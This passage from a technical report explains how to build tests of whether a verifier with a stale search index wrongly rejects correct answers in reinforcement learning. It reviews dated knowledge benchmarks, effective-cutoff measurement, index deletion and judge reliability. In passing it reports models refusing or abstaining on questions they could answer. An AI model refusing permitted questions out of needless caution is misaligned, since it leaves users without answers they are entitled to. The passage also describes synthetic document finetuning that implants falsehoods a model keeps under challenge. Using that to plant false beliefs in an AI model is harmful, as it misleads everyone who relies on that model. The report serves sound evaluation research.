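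Comparing the two dates misses any fact that began and ended between them. If an interim mayor served from March to April and a successor took over in May, comparing January with June shows only the successor. A policy whose training data ends in April might name the interim mayor, and the test set would list that answer as neither old nor new. The second date should therefore be as close as possible to the policy's cutoff.

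The released version is now mainly of historical interest, because many of its "new" answers from 2023 have probably changed again. But Ammar Khodja and colleagues designed the program to accept any two dates. A researcher using Li and colleagues' July 2025 index and a policy with a January 2026 cutoff could run it on Wikidata from those two months.

### Database edits that don't reflect a change in the world

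A difference between two versions of Wikidata may only mean that editors have reorganized it. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, compared versions from April 2021 and April 2023 to build MQuAKE-T, a set of questions about real changes. They found that most differences were changes to the schema, which determines how the database classifies things. For example, editors had reclassified the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". Both answers are correct, so a verifier that accepts the old one has made no mistake.

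Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by picking six relations by hand, such as head of government, in which a difference was likely to reflect a real event. This method is reliable but covers few kinds of fact. WikiFactDiff covers 675 relations because its rules use evidence of when a fact held, but it depends on editors having entered the dates correctly.

Corrections and vandalism cause similar problems. If an editor corrects a politician's birthplace between two snapshots, the snapshots will differ even though the old value was never true. A snapshot may also include a vandalized entry.

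The full edit history helps to sort these out. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) extracts the changes from 2.3 billion Wikidata revisions, with the old value, the new value, the time and the editor's comment. It counts an edit as reverted if a later one restores the previous value within four weeks, and a researcher could use the same test to discard short-lived changes. An edit may be made well after the event, though, as when an editor records a March handover in May. The data also ends in June 2025, so anyone working with a later snapshot has to run the WiDiff program on a newer copy of the history.

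### Comparing two revisions of a page

Verifiers usually read prose, which may have changed earlier or later than the database. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow an instruction to use only information from before a given date. To recognize facts from after that date, it compares the prose directly.

The Wikipedia part of the benchmark draws on the most viewed pages. GPT-4o identified topics whose available information had changed substantially around some year after 2010. Each of the 630 items includes the page revision closest to the cutoff and the latest revision. A model had to write short factual claims about the topic using only what was known before the cutoff, and a second model checked each claim against both revisions. A claim counted as a leak of later knowledge if the latest revision supported it and the earlier one didn't.

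A stale-index experiment uses the kind of claim that *ExAnte* counts as a leak. The earlier revision stands in for the old index, and the later one stands in for the up-to-date index of a *fresh verifier*, which is otherwise the same verifier. If a claim is true but only the later revision supports it, the verifier with the old index might wrongly reject it.

The method needs three changes for this purpose. A claim that the earlier revision doesn't support may be a new fact or one that replaced an older fact, so the checker also has to test whether the earlier revision contradicts the claim. The later revision will contain some old facts that editors added late, such as a paragraph about a company's early years, and only the date of the event can exclude these. The revision closest to a date may fall just after it, so it is better to use the last revision before that date.

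Liu, Wei and colleagues report that using two revisions of a page to detect leaks worked about as well as tracking all those in between. For a stale-index test, however, the later revision should date from around the policy's cutoff, because today's page may no longer list, for example, a mayor who was in office then.

### Checking the old index

Whichever method finds the change, the researcher still has to check what the verifier will retrieve. The city's page may show the old mayor while a list of regional politicians already includes the new one. Searching the old index for the new answer as well as for the question helps catch such conflicts.

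Changes announced in advance are particularly awkward. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its communes. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) turned this reform into 7,995 questions in Vietnamese. The National Assembly had adopted the new provinces on 12 June, so a page from late June could describe either the old provinces or the new ones. For the old passages, they used the last Wikipedia revision from before 12 June that did not yet describe the reform, and for the new ones, only revisions from after 15 July. Questions about a mayor who is elected in November and takes office in January need the same kind of buffer between old and new passages.

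Most communes have no Wikipedia article, so Phan and Nguyen generated dated passages from official tables. These supply the new passage for 79 percent of the questions. They are accurate and precisely dated, but more uniform than anything a verifier would find on the web.

### Wording the questions and confirming the answers

A good question names the subject without hinting at the old or new answer. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a benchmark of outdated facts in the memory of AI agents, uses the form "Which team does S currently play for?" Both answers fit this question equally well.

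The word "currently" is convenient but ambiguous, since a model may answer as of some earlier time. Phan and Nguyen found 20 models that had information about the Vietnamese reform. When asked about an old address without a date, 14 of them gave the new province alone at most 11 percent of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100 percent.

A date in the question can also affect the verifier, because it reads the question too. If the question says "as of June", a verifier with January pages could find no contradiction and stop wrongly rejecting the correct answer. A researcher should therefore test the question on the verifier with and without the date before choosing a wording.

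The new answer needs confirmation from a second, independent source. Phan and Nguyen took their answers from a table published by Vietnam's statistics office and compared it with a table built independently by others. The two tables matched on 10,564 of the 10,565 pairs of old and new communes in the official table, and the legal texts settled the disagreements. Few topics are so well documented, but a city's website or a dated news report is usually enough to confirm a new mayor.

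### Facts that stayed the same

The comparison facts, or controls, let a researcher separate the effect of the stale index from other effects of training. They should be facts that might have changed. The chemical symbol for gold is a poor control for a mayor's name, because nobody expects the symbol to change and models get it right too reliably.

WikiFactDiff supplies a starting point, because for the triples in its updates it lists up to ten neighboring facts with the same relation and a similar subject, such as the population of another city. Ammar Khodja and colleagues included them to check whether editing one fact damages a model's knowledge of others. They took the neighbors from the older version of Wikidata, so some will have changed too. A researcher should keep only the neighbors that are the same in both versions, then confirm them in another source, since an entry may look stable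 only because nobody updated it.

ViAdminShift takes its controls and its changed facts from the same event, a reform that merged 52 provinces and left 11 alone. Phan and Nguyen sort the questions about communes into four groups by whether the province changed and whether the commune changed. If neither did, a wrong answer can't normally be blamed on knowledge that predates the reform. Such cases are rare because only 127 of the 10,035 communes kept their name, type and territory.

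Another option is to match questions by how often their answers tend to change. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, present RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions, each labeled with the expected time until its answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never". A "within a year" question whose answer did change could be paired with another "within a year" question whose answer didn't. The labels are approximate. A Llama model assigned them by majority over 13 attempts, and their accuracy was 76 percent in a human evaluation.

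### What existing question sets offer

Several published sets contain some of the necessary parts. TempLAMA, from 2022, gives the answers to Wikidata questions for each year from 2010 to 2020, so it includes old answers but dates changes only to the year. Murshed found 900 facts in it that had exactly one answer for each year, but only eight of these never changed, which leaves almost no controls. The set is also now too old for this purpose, because its latest answers are about six years old and many will have changed again.

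StreamingQA has about 410,000 questions drawn from news and RealTimeQA about 5,000, by Piryani and colleagues' count. News is dated and is a natural source of new facts, but a report that someone has taken office doesn't always include the predecessor's name. A researcher would have to find the old answers and the controls separately. The early questions in both sets also predate current models by years.

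FreshQA has 600 human-written questions, with answers that its makers update periodically. Comparing two releases would show which answers changed. But the set is small, and a gap of a few months may contain only a handful of changes.

Phan and Nguyen also describe two sets that come closer to the full design. EvolvingQA has 23,283 edited facts with their outdated answers and 49,504 unchanged facts, but it covers Wikipedia edits from 2023. WikiRecentChanges is much more current, with about 2,400 Wikidata changes from 2025 and 2,381 stable facts, but it doesn't score outdated answers separately.

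| Question set | Old answers | Date of the change | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA | Yes | Year | Very few |
| StreamingQA | To be looked up | From the news article | To be added |
| RealTimeQA | To be looked up | From the news article | To be added |
| FreshQA | By comparing releases | Between two releases | Some |
| RecencyQA | No | No, only an expected rate of change | Can be matched by label |
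| EvolvingQA | Yes | Month | Yes |
| WikiRecentChanges | To be looked up | Within 2025 | Yes |
| ViAdminShift | Yes, with few exceptions | Exact day | Yes |

ViAdminShift is the only one of these that combines old answers, an exact date and controls from the same event. It covers one reform in one language, so a result might depend on how well the policy handles Vietnamese place names. A broader test would require running the WikiFactDiff program on recent dates and adding the index checks by hand.

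Any such set also goes out of date. During 2026, three Vietnamese provinces became centrally run cities and 22 communes changed type. Four ViAdminShift questions now have answers that are correct only as of 1 July 2025, the date Phan and Nguyen give for the version.

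## Establishing that the policy knows what the verifier lacks

The index lacks mayors who took office after the snapshot date, but the policy may not know them either, so it must be tested on each fact before training begins. Comparing the snapshot date with the model's reported cutoff is not enough, because the cutoff gives only the end of the training data. The training data for a model with a May cutoff may contain the new mayor's name twice and the old mayor's name thousands of times.

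### What a reported cutoff leaves open

A model's knowledge often declines well before its reported cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested language models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the event dates at which their scores dropped. OpenAI gives mid-2024 as the cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its reported cutoff. Its refusal rate rose at the same points, from 29 to 47 to 95 percent, so it may have declined some questions out of caution rather than ignorance.

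A model's knowledge can also extend past its reported cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says this can be by up to a few months and treats the release date as the only strict upper limit. Some developers don't report a cutoff. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Re-Search* (2026) had to rely on an outside estimate of December 2024.

Asking the model doesn't reliably establish what it knows either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US economic facts, such as the inflation rate in a given month. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76 percent of the facts but claimed to know only 38 percent. Among the facts it said it did not know, it was right on 75 percent of those from the period its training covered well and 33 percent of those from later, close to the 27 percent expected from guessing. Llama-3.3-70B instead overstated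 its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff, but it kept claiming to know facts up to early 2023.

### Measuring an effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that a model's knowledge matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. Their measure is *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

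$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is low for text that the model predicts well, which tends to include text it saw often in training. For each month, Cheng and colleagues computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every article, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

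Three families of models trained on the Pile had their minimum in March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models had theirs in mid-2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

The difference comes from old copies of Wikipedia articles on the web. RedPajama also included large web crawls, and a crawl from 2023 picks up many pages that reproduce articles as they stood years earlier. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in the training data came from versions older than 2023. Deduplication programs miss copies with small differences, sometimes only in the spacing. The FalconRW training data excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the resulting model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles. The Pile avoided the problem by including its Wikipedia copy three times,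 which outweighed the older versions. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the measurement on five later models, whose training data runs to December 2023, and finds the same pattern.

| Model | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Months before the end of the training data |
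|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | October 2018 | 62 |
| OLMo2-7B | September 2018 | 63 |
| Llama3.2-1B | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama3.2-3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama3.1-8B | May 2019 | 55 |

They treat these gaps as errors because they want to estimate where the training data ends, and they propose a grammatical test to do so. The model continues a phrase such as "In 2022 there", and the first year for which it prefers "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were" counts as its current year. Across 13 models, this estimate missed the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. Verb tense is a good guide to how far the training text extends, while perplexity identifies the version of Wikipedia that the model reproduces best.

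A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still know later facts, but on average the older wording of an article has left a stronger trace in it than the newer wording. That is a bad sign particularly for facts that have been replaced. New facts may be less affected, since no earlier version competes with them. When Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on *New York Times* articles grouped by publication date, perplexity rose just where the training data ended.

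Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events and offices, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, phrasing each question three ways. The base models, which had no training in following instructions, gave the answer that was current in 2023 only 4 percent of the time. They gave a valid but older answer 81 percent of the time and an invalid one 15 percent of the time. The instruction-tuned versions gave the current answer 25 percent of the time and refused 54 percent of the time. These models are small, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but many experiments with factuality rewards use policies of about this size.

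### Five states of temporal knowledge

Some kinds of wrong answer rule a question out of the experiment. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) sorts answers by comparing them with a dated list of everyone who has held a position. Its dataset has 3,511 queries over 1,342 facts from Wikidata, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. A fact has *drifted* if its correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the one in the paper's April 2026 copy of Wikidata. The examples below come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the paper's cutoff of September 2022 for that model.

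| State | Drifted since the cutoff? | What the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Mark Carney as chair of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder, whose term ended before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, when it was Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | A wrong holder, whose term ended before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when it was Luis Enrique |
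| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when it was Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that matches no recorded holder | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, when it was Jelavić |

These states are defined relative to the policy's cutoff, not the verifier's snapshot date. In the mayor example, the handover in March comes after the January snapshot but before the policy's cutoff in May, so the fact has not drifted. A policy that names the new mayor is stable-correct, and the question can expose a wrong rejection. A policy that names the old mayor gives an anachronism, which the stale verifier would accept. If the handover came after May, naming the old mayor would be obsolete-current, and the test should exclude the question because the policy's training data would predate the handover.

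Anachronisms are common. Llama-3.1-8B gave 335, compared with 538 stable-correct answers, and Gemma-2-9B gave 545, compared with 763. However, Elbadry and colleagues assign drift by date, whether or not the model ever learned the answer that was correct at its cutoff, so some anachronisms probably reflect ignorance. Wikidata's list may also be incomplete, so a "confabulation" could be a real former coach.

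A confident answer is not evidence that the model has learned of a change. Elbadry and colleagues tried to identify drifted facts with existing measures of uncertainty, correctness and consistency, but all the measures performed close to chance on average.

### When the model knows the newer answer but prefers the older one

A model that has learned both names could also produce an anachronism by giving the wrong one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such cases in four base models, using 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata. They compared the probabilities each model gives to the old and new names after a plain question ("Who is the head of government of X?") and after a dated one ("As of 2023, who was the head of government of X?").

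They first set aside the changes that a model seemed not to know, keeping a change only if the newer holder's name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question. Between 28 and 66 percent of the changes passed, depending on the model. In 4.1 to 10.3 percent of these, the model preferred the older holder after the plain question but the newer one after the dated question. Putting a short date prefix before the plain question made the model prefer the newer holder in 61 to 81 percent of those cases, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date answer did so in only 15 to 42 percent.

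Hossain and colleagues had selected the cases by their response to a dated question, so the figures for the date prefix mainly show that the effect survives a change of wording. The filter is also lenient, since a log-probability of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent per token. Choosing between two supplied names is also easier than producing one. When the base models generated text freely, they often didn't name anyone, and none of the interventions reliably got them to name the newer holder. A policy in reinforcement learning has to produce the name itself, so a test of its knowledge should use generated answers.

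The position of the date matters too. Phan and Nguyen tested models that had information about Vietnam's 2025 reform. Putting today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) did little when the models answered without reasoning first, and 10 of the 12 still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These were single runs on 80 addresses, but they support putting the date in the question.

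### A test of prior knowledge

A workable test uses the exact model that will enter training, with the same prompt format and sampling settings but no access to search. Suppose a researcher writes three phrasings of each question, such as "Who is the mayor of X?" and "Name the current mayor of X", and then adds a date to a copy of each phrasing. Sampling 16 answers to every version gives, for each question, 48 answers to prompts with a date and 48 to prompts without one. A program then sorts them into the new answer, the stale answer, abstentions and anything else.

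A prompt may contain a date even if the question doesn't. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that the chat templates of several model families, which format a conversation before the model reads it, insert the current date next to a knowledge cutoff. The template for Llama models gives a cutoff of December 2023, and some dates beside it led to refusals or arguments about the date. A researcher should print the full formatted prompt, then remove the inserted date or hold it fixed.

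The next step is to apply a threshold chosen before looking at the results. The 80 and 20 percent in this table are examples, and a careful study would check that its conclusions hold at other values.

| New answer with a date | New answer without a date | Interpretation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | At least 80% | The policy knows the fact and uses it | Main test |
| At least 80% | Below 80% | The policy knows the fact but doesn't reliably volunteer it | Separate group |
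| 20 to 80% | Any | The policy knows the fact some of the time | Separate group |
| Below 20% | Any | Little sign of knowledge | Exclude from the main test |

The 80 percent threshold should hold for each phrasing as well as overall, because one lucky wording can raise the average. GPT-5's results show that a model can answer "I don't know" about facts it knows, so the policy should be asked again for its best guess on any question where it often abstains. The dated prompts remain useful after training, when the policy may still know an answer that it no longer gives by default.

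Guessing is a smaller problem for replaced facts than for most questions. Qian and colleagues had to drop 47 percent of their numerical facts because repeating the previous month's value would have given the right answer, whereas repeating the old answer to a replaced fact is always wrong. But a policy might still guess that the deputy mayor took over, or name the favorite in an election it had read about. We can estimate how often such guesses succeed by asking about handovers after the model's release, since the policy cannot have read about the outcome. It is also useful to ask who was mayor in January. A policy that names the new mayor for that month too has linked the name to the city without learning when the change happened.

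Facts in the middle group, which the policy only half knows, need separate treatment. If the policy names the new mayor 95 percent of the time, $0.95^8$, or about 66 percent, of its groups of eight contain only that answer and give GRPO no direct training signal. The share falls to 17 percent if the policy names the mayor 80 percent of the time, and to less than half a percent at 50 percent. Wrong rejections therefore affect training much more often on half-known facts, but a later decline on these facts is harder to interpret because any training might erode such weak knowledge. Averaging firmly known and half-known facts together would hide both effects.

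### Why scores fall after selection

Selecting questions by a noisy score creates a decline that has nothing to do with training. Suppose that for each of 1,000 questions the policy gives the new answer with a probability of exactly 60 percent. A researcher samples eight answers to each question and keeps those with at least seven correct. The chance of passing is

$$8(0.6)^7(0.4) + (0.6)^8 \approx 0.106$$

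so about 106 questions pass by luck. Their average score in this sample is 89 percent. If the researcher samples them again, the average will be about 60 percent. With a training run in between, it would look as if the verifier had destroyed a third of the policy's knowledge. This effect is called *regression to the mean*, and it also works upwards: questions selected for low scores tend to improve on the next measurement.

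Sampling more answers per question reduces the bias from selecting questions by their scores. At a true rate of 80 percent, the standard error of a score is about 14 percentage points with eight independent answers and 6 points with 48. Some bias remains even with 48, so the researcher should draw two separate batches of answers before training, using the first to choose which questions to keep and only the second as the baseline. In the example, the second batch would give about 60 percent, and a later score of 60 percent would correctly count as no change.

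A second batch is needed even when the unchanged control facts are selected with the same threshold. If the policy answers questions about long-serving mayors more reliably than questions about new ones, fewer of the controls will have passed by luck, so their scores will fall less on the next measurement.

### Making the gap certain

If too few facts pass the test, a researcher can give the policy newer knowledge or the verifier an older index.

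*TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to add knowledge to a model by continuing its training on the differences between monthly copies of English Wikipedia, using copies from August to December 2021. The researchers' program keeps all of each new article, the new paragraphs in changed articles, and only the sentences that differ within partly changed paragraphs. This leaves about 350 million tokens a month, compared with 4.6 billion in the full encyclopedia. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on each month's differences in turn, using several methods to limit forgetting. The best of these methods matched or beat training on full copies in their tests, with about a twelfth of the computation.

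The researcher would create a knowledge gap by continuing to train the policy on text from after the snapshot date while leaving the verifier's index unchanged. The cleanest cases are handovers that happened after the original model's release, because the policy could have learned about them only from the added text. The researcher can also leave out the passages about some handovers to get a set of similar facts that the policy was never taught.

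Training only on new text can make a model forget older facts, which would also damage the controls. Jang and colleagues tried remedies including mixing in some of the original text, and freezing the model's parameters while training a small set of added ones. They evaluated the models by perplexity, which can improve even when a model still can't answer a question. One pass over the differences may also include only a sentence or two about a new mayor, so the policy still has to pass the test of prior knowledge after this extra training. Every arm of the experiment should start from the resulting model.

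Freezing the index earlier needs no extra training. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to choose the date. It asks a model 200 financial questions about each month and fits the monthly accuracy with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. The last month of the high plateau, called the Transition Start, is a better guide than the point where accuracy reaches the low plateau, because knowledge is already patchy in between. If a similar profile for office holders stayed high until June 2025, an index frozen in June 2024 would lack a year of changes from a period the policy knows well. The profile should use the same kind of fact as the experiment, since a model may know recent interest rates better than recent local office holders.

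An older index is wrong about more facts, so more of the training rewards are wrong, and the experiment may exaggerate the effect of an index only a few months old. Some offices will also have changed holders twice, which leaves two outdated answers to track. The index date is a compromise between a gap wide enough to contain facts the policy knows well and one narrow enough to resemble real training.

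### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

A more direct method is to write the documents from which the policy learns a chosen fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this method, called *synthetic document finetuning*, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They give a language model a description of a world in which the fact is true, and it plans, writes and revises varied documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and papers. The model under study then trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document begins with a marker that the model does not learn to produce. When trained without the marker and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

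Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested whether the model treated them as knowledge. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend its answer against another model over several turns. Models that had learned plausible falsehoods mostly used them in related tasks and usually kept to them even after a warning that their recent training had included something false. Inside the network, these falsehoods also looked similar to true statements. Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, held up less well and were easier to tell apart from true statements. Directly editing the network's parameters worked poorly, and stating the falsehood in a prompt produced beliefs that the model abandoned when challenged.

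Even a well-implanted fact is learned differently from one in pretraining. An ordinary mayor appears in a handful of pretraining pages, scattered among billions of others and mixed with pages about the predecessor, whereas an implanted fact appears in tens of thousands of documents that all agree, in a short final stage of training. The resulting belief could be stronger than if the same fact had been learned in pretraining, or easier for later training to undo, so results with implanted facts may not carry over to facts the policy learned in pretraining. The model may also still respond as if its knowledge ended at the original cutoff. When Slocum and colleagues asked about implanted events from after the cutoff, the trained model refused 20 percent of the time on the grounds that the event was too recent, compared with 50 percent for the original model.

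A fact implanted to test for wrong rejections should be true. If a researcher teaches the policy that a fictitious person is mayor, the verifier is right to reject the name, and the policy becomes more accurate by dropping it. That test can still show whether the policy reports what it believes, but not whether the reward punishes correct answers. Implanting a real change of mayor from after the model's release avoids this problem, because an up-to-date index would support the answer.

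## Deleting documents from the verifier's index

A dated snapshot creates a gap only for recent facts, and many policies can reliably state few of those. Corpus ablation, which means deleting documents from the verifier's index, also works for older facts. Suppose a city's mayor has held office since 2023, and the policy names her in every sample. If a researcher deletes from the index every page that names her, the policy's answer is still correct, but the verifier no longer has evidence for it.

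Deleting documents makes test questions much easier to find, because the researcher can start from what the policy knows and create the gap afterwards. But an old fact has had time to spread, so other documents in the index may repeat it, and the language model inside the verifier has probably learned it too. If the verifier still accepts the true answer for either reason, the reward hasn't changed and the deletion hasn't created a gap to study.

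### Deleting every document or only the newer ones

A researcher can delete every document that says who the mayor is, or delete only the newer ones and leave an older page that names the previous mayor. To test whether training can push a policy towards a false answer, the researcher has to keep the older page. Deleting every document is more useful for studying omission, since a support rule still gives a higher reward to a long profile of the city that leaves the mayor out than to one that names her.

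Deleting only the newer documents requires a fact that replaced an earlier one, as the name of a city's current mayor usually does and a person's birthplace does not. The index must also contain an older document that states the earlier fact, but a copy of Wikipedia has only one version of each page. In that case, the researcher can replace the city's page with its last revision from before the new mayor took office. The index then contains what a real outdated snapshot would, but only for that city.

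A search will usually still return passages after the documents covering a fact are deleted. A retriever that always returns five passages will return the next five best matches. For a question about a city's mayor, these may be about the deputy mayor or another city with the same name. In a setup like that of Chen, Asai and colleagues, which requires at least three saved pages per prompt, a thorough deletion could leave fewer than three and so remove the question from training.

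### A paired test with a shadow corpus

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested complete deletion on Munin, a research assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. They took 50 multiple-choice questions from a biology benchmark, each answered by a single paper in the collection, and put each question to the assistant twice. It searched the full index of about 68,500 papers the first time and a *shadow corpus* the second time, which was a copy of the index without the 49 source papers and their 2,247 passages. They blocked web access both times so that the assistant couldn't find a deleted paper online.

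The test used three language models. The last three columns of the table cover only the questions that a model answered correctly with the papers present.

| Model | Refused, papers present | Refused, papers deleted | Correct before, refused after | Correct before and after | Correct before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30% | 86% | 28 of 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 92% | 24 of 27 | 2 | 1 |
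| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 16 of 20 | 2 | 0 |

The scoring program could not classify the other two gpt-oss-20b answers. With the papers deleted, all three models answered only 4 percent of the 50 questions correctly.

That figure is surprisingly low, because on a larger set of 199 questions from the same benchmark, the models got 34 to 41 percent right from memory and guesswork alone. Munin's design probably explains most of the difference. Its reading tool has to quote a sentence that supports the answer or report that it found none. Before the developers added a check for missing papers, the assistant refused to answer only 20 percent of the questions whose source they had removed. After the upgrade, it refused 67 percent. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on the system around the language model as well as on the index.

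Before every run, Fischer and colleagues confirmed that all 49 papers could be found in the full index and none in the shadow corpus. The deletion still failed at first because the papers remained in a second index, which searches passages instead of whole papers and was added to Munin after they wrote the deletion procedure. They discarded the affected setup once they noticed, and removed the papers from both indexes in every run they report.

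Munin answers questions, and its answers don't train another model. A verifier judges an answer that the policy has already given, so it can search for the mayor's name as well as her office and may find a page that the question alone would miss. The verifier's language model may also recognize the correct name even if it would not have produced it. A verifier with a binary reward can't decline to give a score, so it has to give a 0 or a 1 even when evidence is missing. The equivalent measurement is how much its verdicts change when it scores the same fixed answers with the full index and with the reduced one.

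### Finding every copy of the fact

Deleting the page that states a fact most clearly often leaves the fact available elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. Benchmarks for such documents usually mark one place as the source of each answer. For 19.5 percent of 154 test questions from the benchmark MMLongBench-Doc, another place in the document stated the same fact with the same value. A later human review found copies that the first annotation had missed, and suggests the true share is about 30 percent. Copies existed for 54 percent of the questions about financial reports, but only 4 percent of those about tutorial slides.

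They then took questions with at least one other copy of the fact and covered the gold location. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still correctly answered 86 percent of the questions it had gotten right before, but only 31 percent when they also covered every known copy. Across four models, 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct when only the gold location was covered but became wrong when the known copies were covered too. When the fact seemed to appear only at the gold location, 11 to 33 percent of the correct answers stayed correct after that location was covered.

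These experiments used six-page inputs chosen to contain a copy, so the percentages don't apply to a search index. A fact is likely to be harder to remove from an index of millions of pages, because it may appear in many places. The mayor's name, for example, may be on the city's page, on her own page, in a list of mayors and in an article about the last election.

Removing information is even harder when the verifier searches the open web. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking organizations with Google search results. They found that excluding the fact-checking article about a claim doesn't remove its verdict, because other organizations check the same claim and sites such as Pinterest repeat the result. They searched for telltale web addresses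 and phrases and found leaked verdicts for 69.7 percent of 16,244 misinformation claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32.

A researcher can look for copies in five steps:

1. Write the fact as one sentence, and list the words that any copy would have to contain, including other spellings of the mayor's name.
2. Search the whole index for those words. Also run a keyword search and a search by meaning, using both the sentence and the test question.
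3. Have a language model read each result and decide whether it states the fact, implies it, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.
4. Delete the passages that state or imply the fact, then search again, because passages that ranked too low to appear the first time will have moved up.
5. Read a sample of the remaining passages by hand.

Yuan and colleagues use a procedure much like the first three steps. *RARE* (2026), which builds retrieval tests for collections with many near-duplicates, also starts with a deliberately loose search by meaning and leaves the strict check to a language model. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that a system should decline to answer, explains why the second step needs two kinds of query. It treats a fact as absent only if a search for the fact finds nothing that states or directly implies it and a search for the question finds nothing that answers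 it.

The language model's check in the third step makes the deletion more precise but misses copies. When Yuan and colleagues accepted every passage with a matching word or number, they found 88 percent of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages they flagged had one, since a figure such as "41%" can refer to many things. When a small model checked each passage, 68 percent of the flagged pages had a copy, but they found only 55 percent of the pages with copies. Masking without the check also covered three times the area and changed the result on 9.5 percent of the control questions that the models had answered correctly, compared with 3.3 percent with the check.

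A missed copy is usually worse than an unnecessary deletion, because one remaining page can close the knowledge gap. A mayor's full name is also much rarer than "41%". It is therefore reasonable to delete every passage that contains both her name and the city's, and to use the language model mainly to find indirect evidence. Some of that evidence may be split between two passages, such as one reporting that the deputy became mayor in 2023 and another naming the deputy.

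Deleting passages removes less unrelated evidence than deleting whole pages. Deleting a city's whole page, for example, would also remove the verifier's evidence for the city's population and history. The verifier would then wrongly reject correct answers to training questions about those topics, which the experiment did not intend.

### What the verifier's model already knows

Deleting every copy of a document from the index may not change the verifier's verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed supporting evidence over several rounds and found that fact-checking models often kept the same verdict. As more evidence was removed, the models' internal states also became more like their states when they see only the claim and must judge it from memory.

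In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a supplied answer contradicts a model's memory. They tested 13 models as judges on questions from four datasets. A judge gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. They replaced the true reference with a false one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible alternative written by GPT-5. A judge that follows the reference should then reject the true answer and accept a false answer that matches the reference.

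Many judges were unreliable. With random replacements on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0 to 36.2 percent. GPT-5 was much more reliable and lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

These accuracies combine two errors that affect a training reward differently. The next table separates them for five of the judges when the reference is false, using random replacements on SciQ and plausible replacements on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions.

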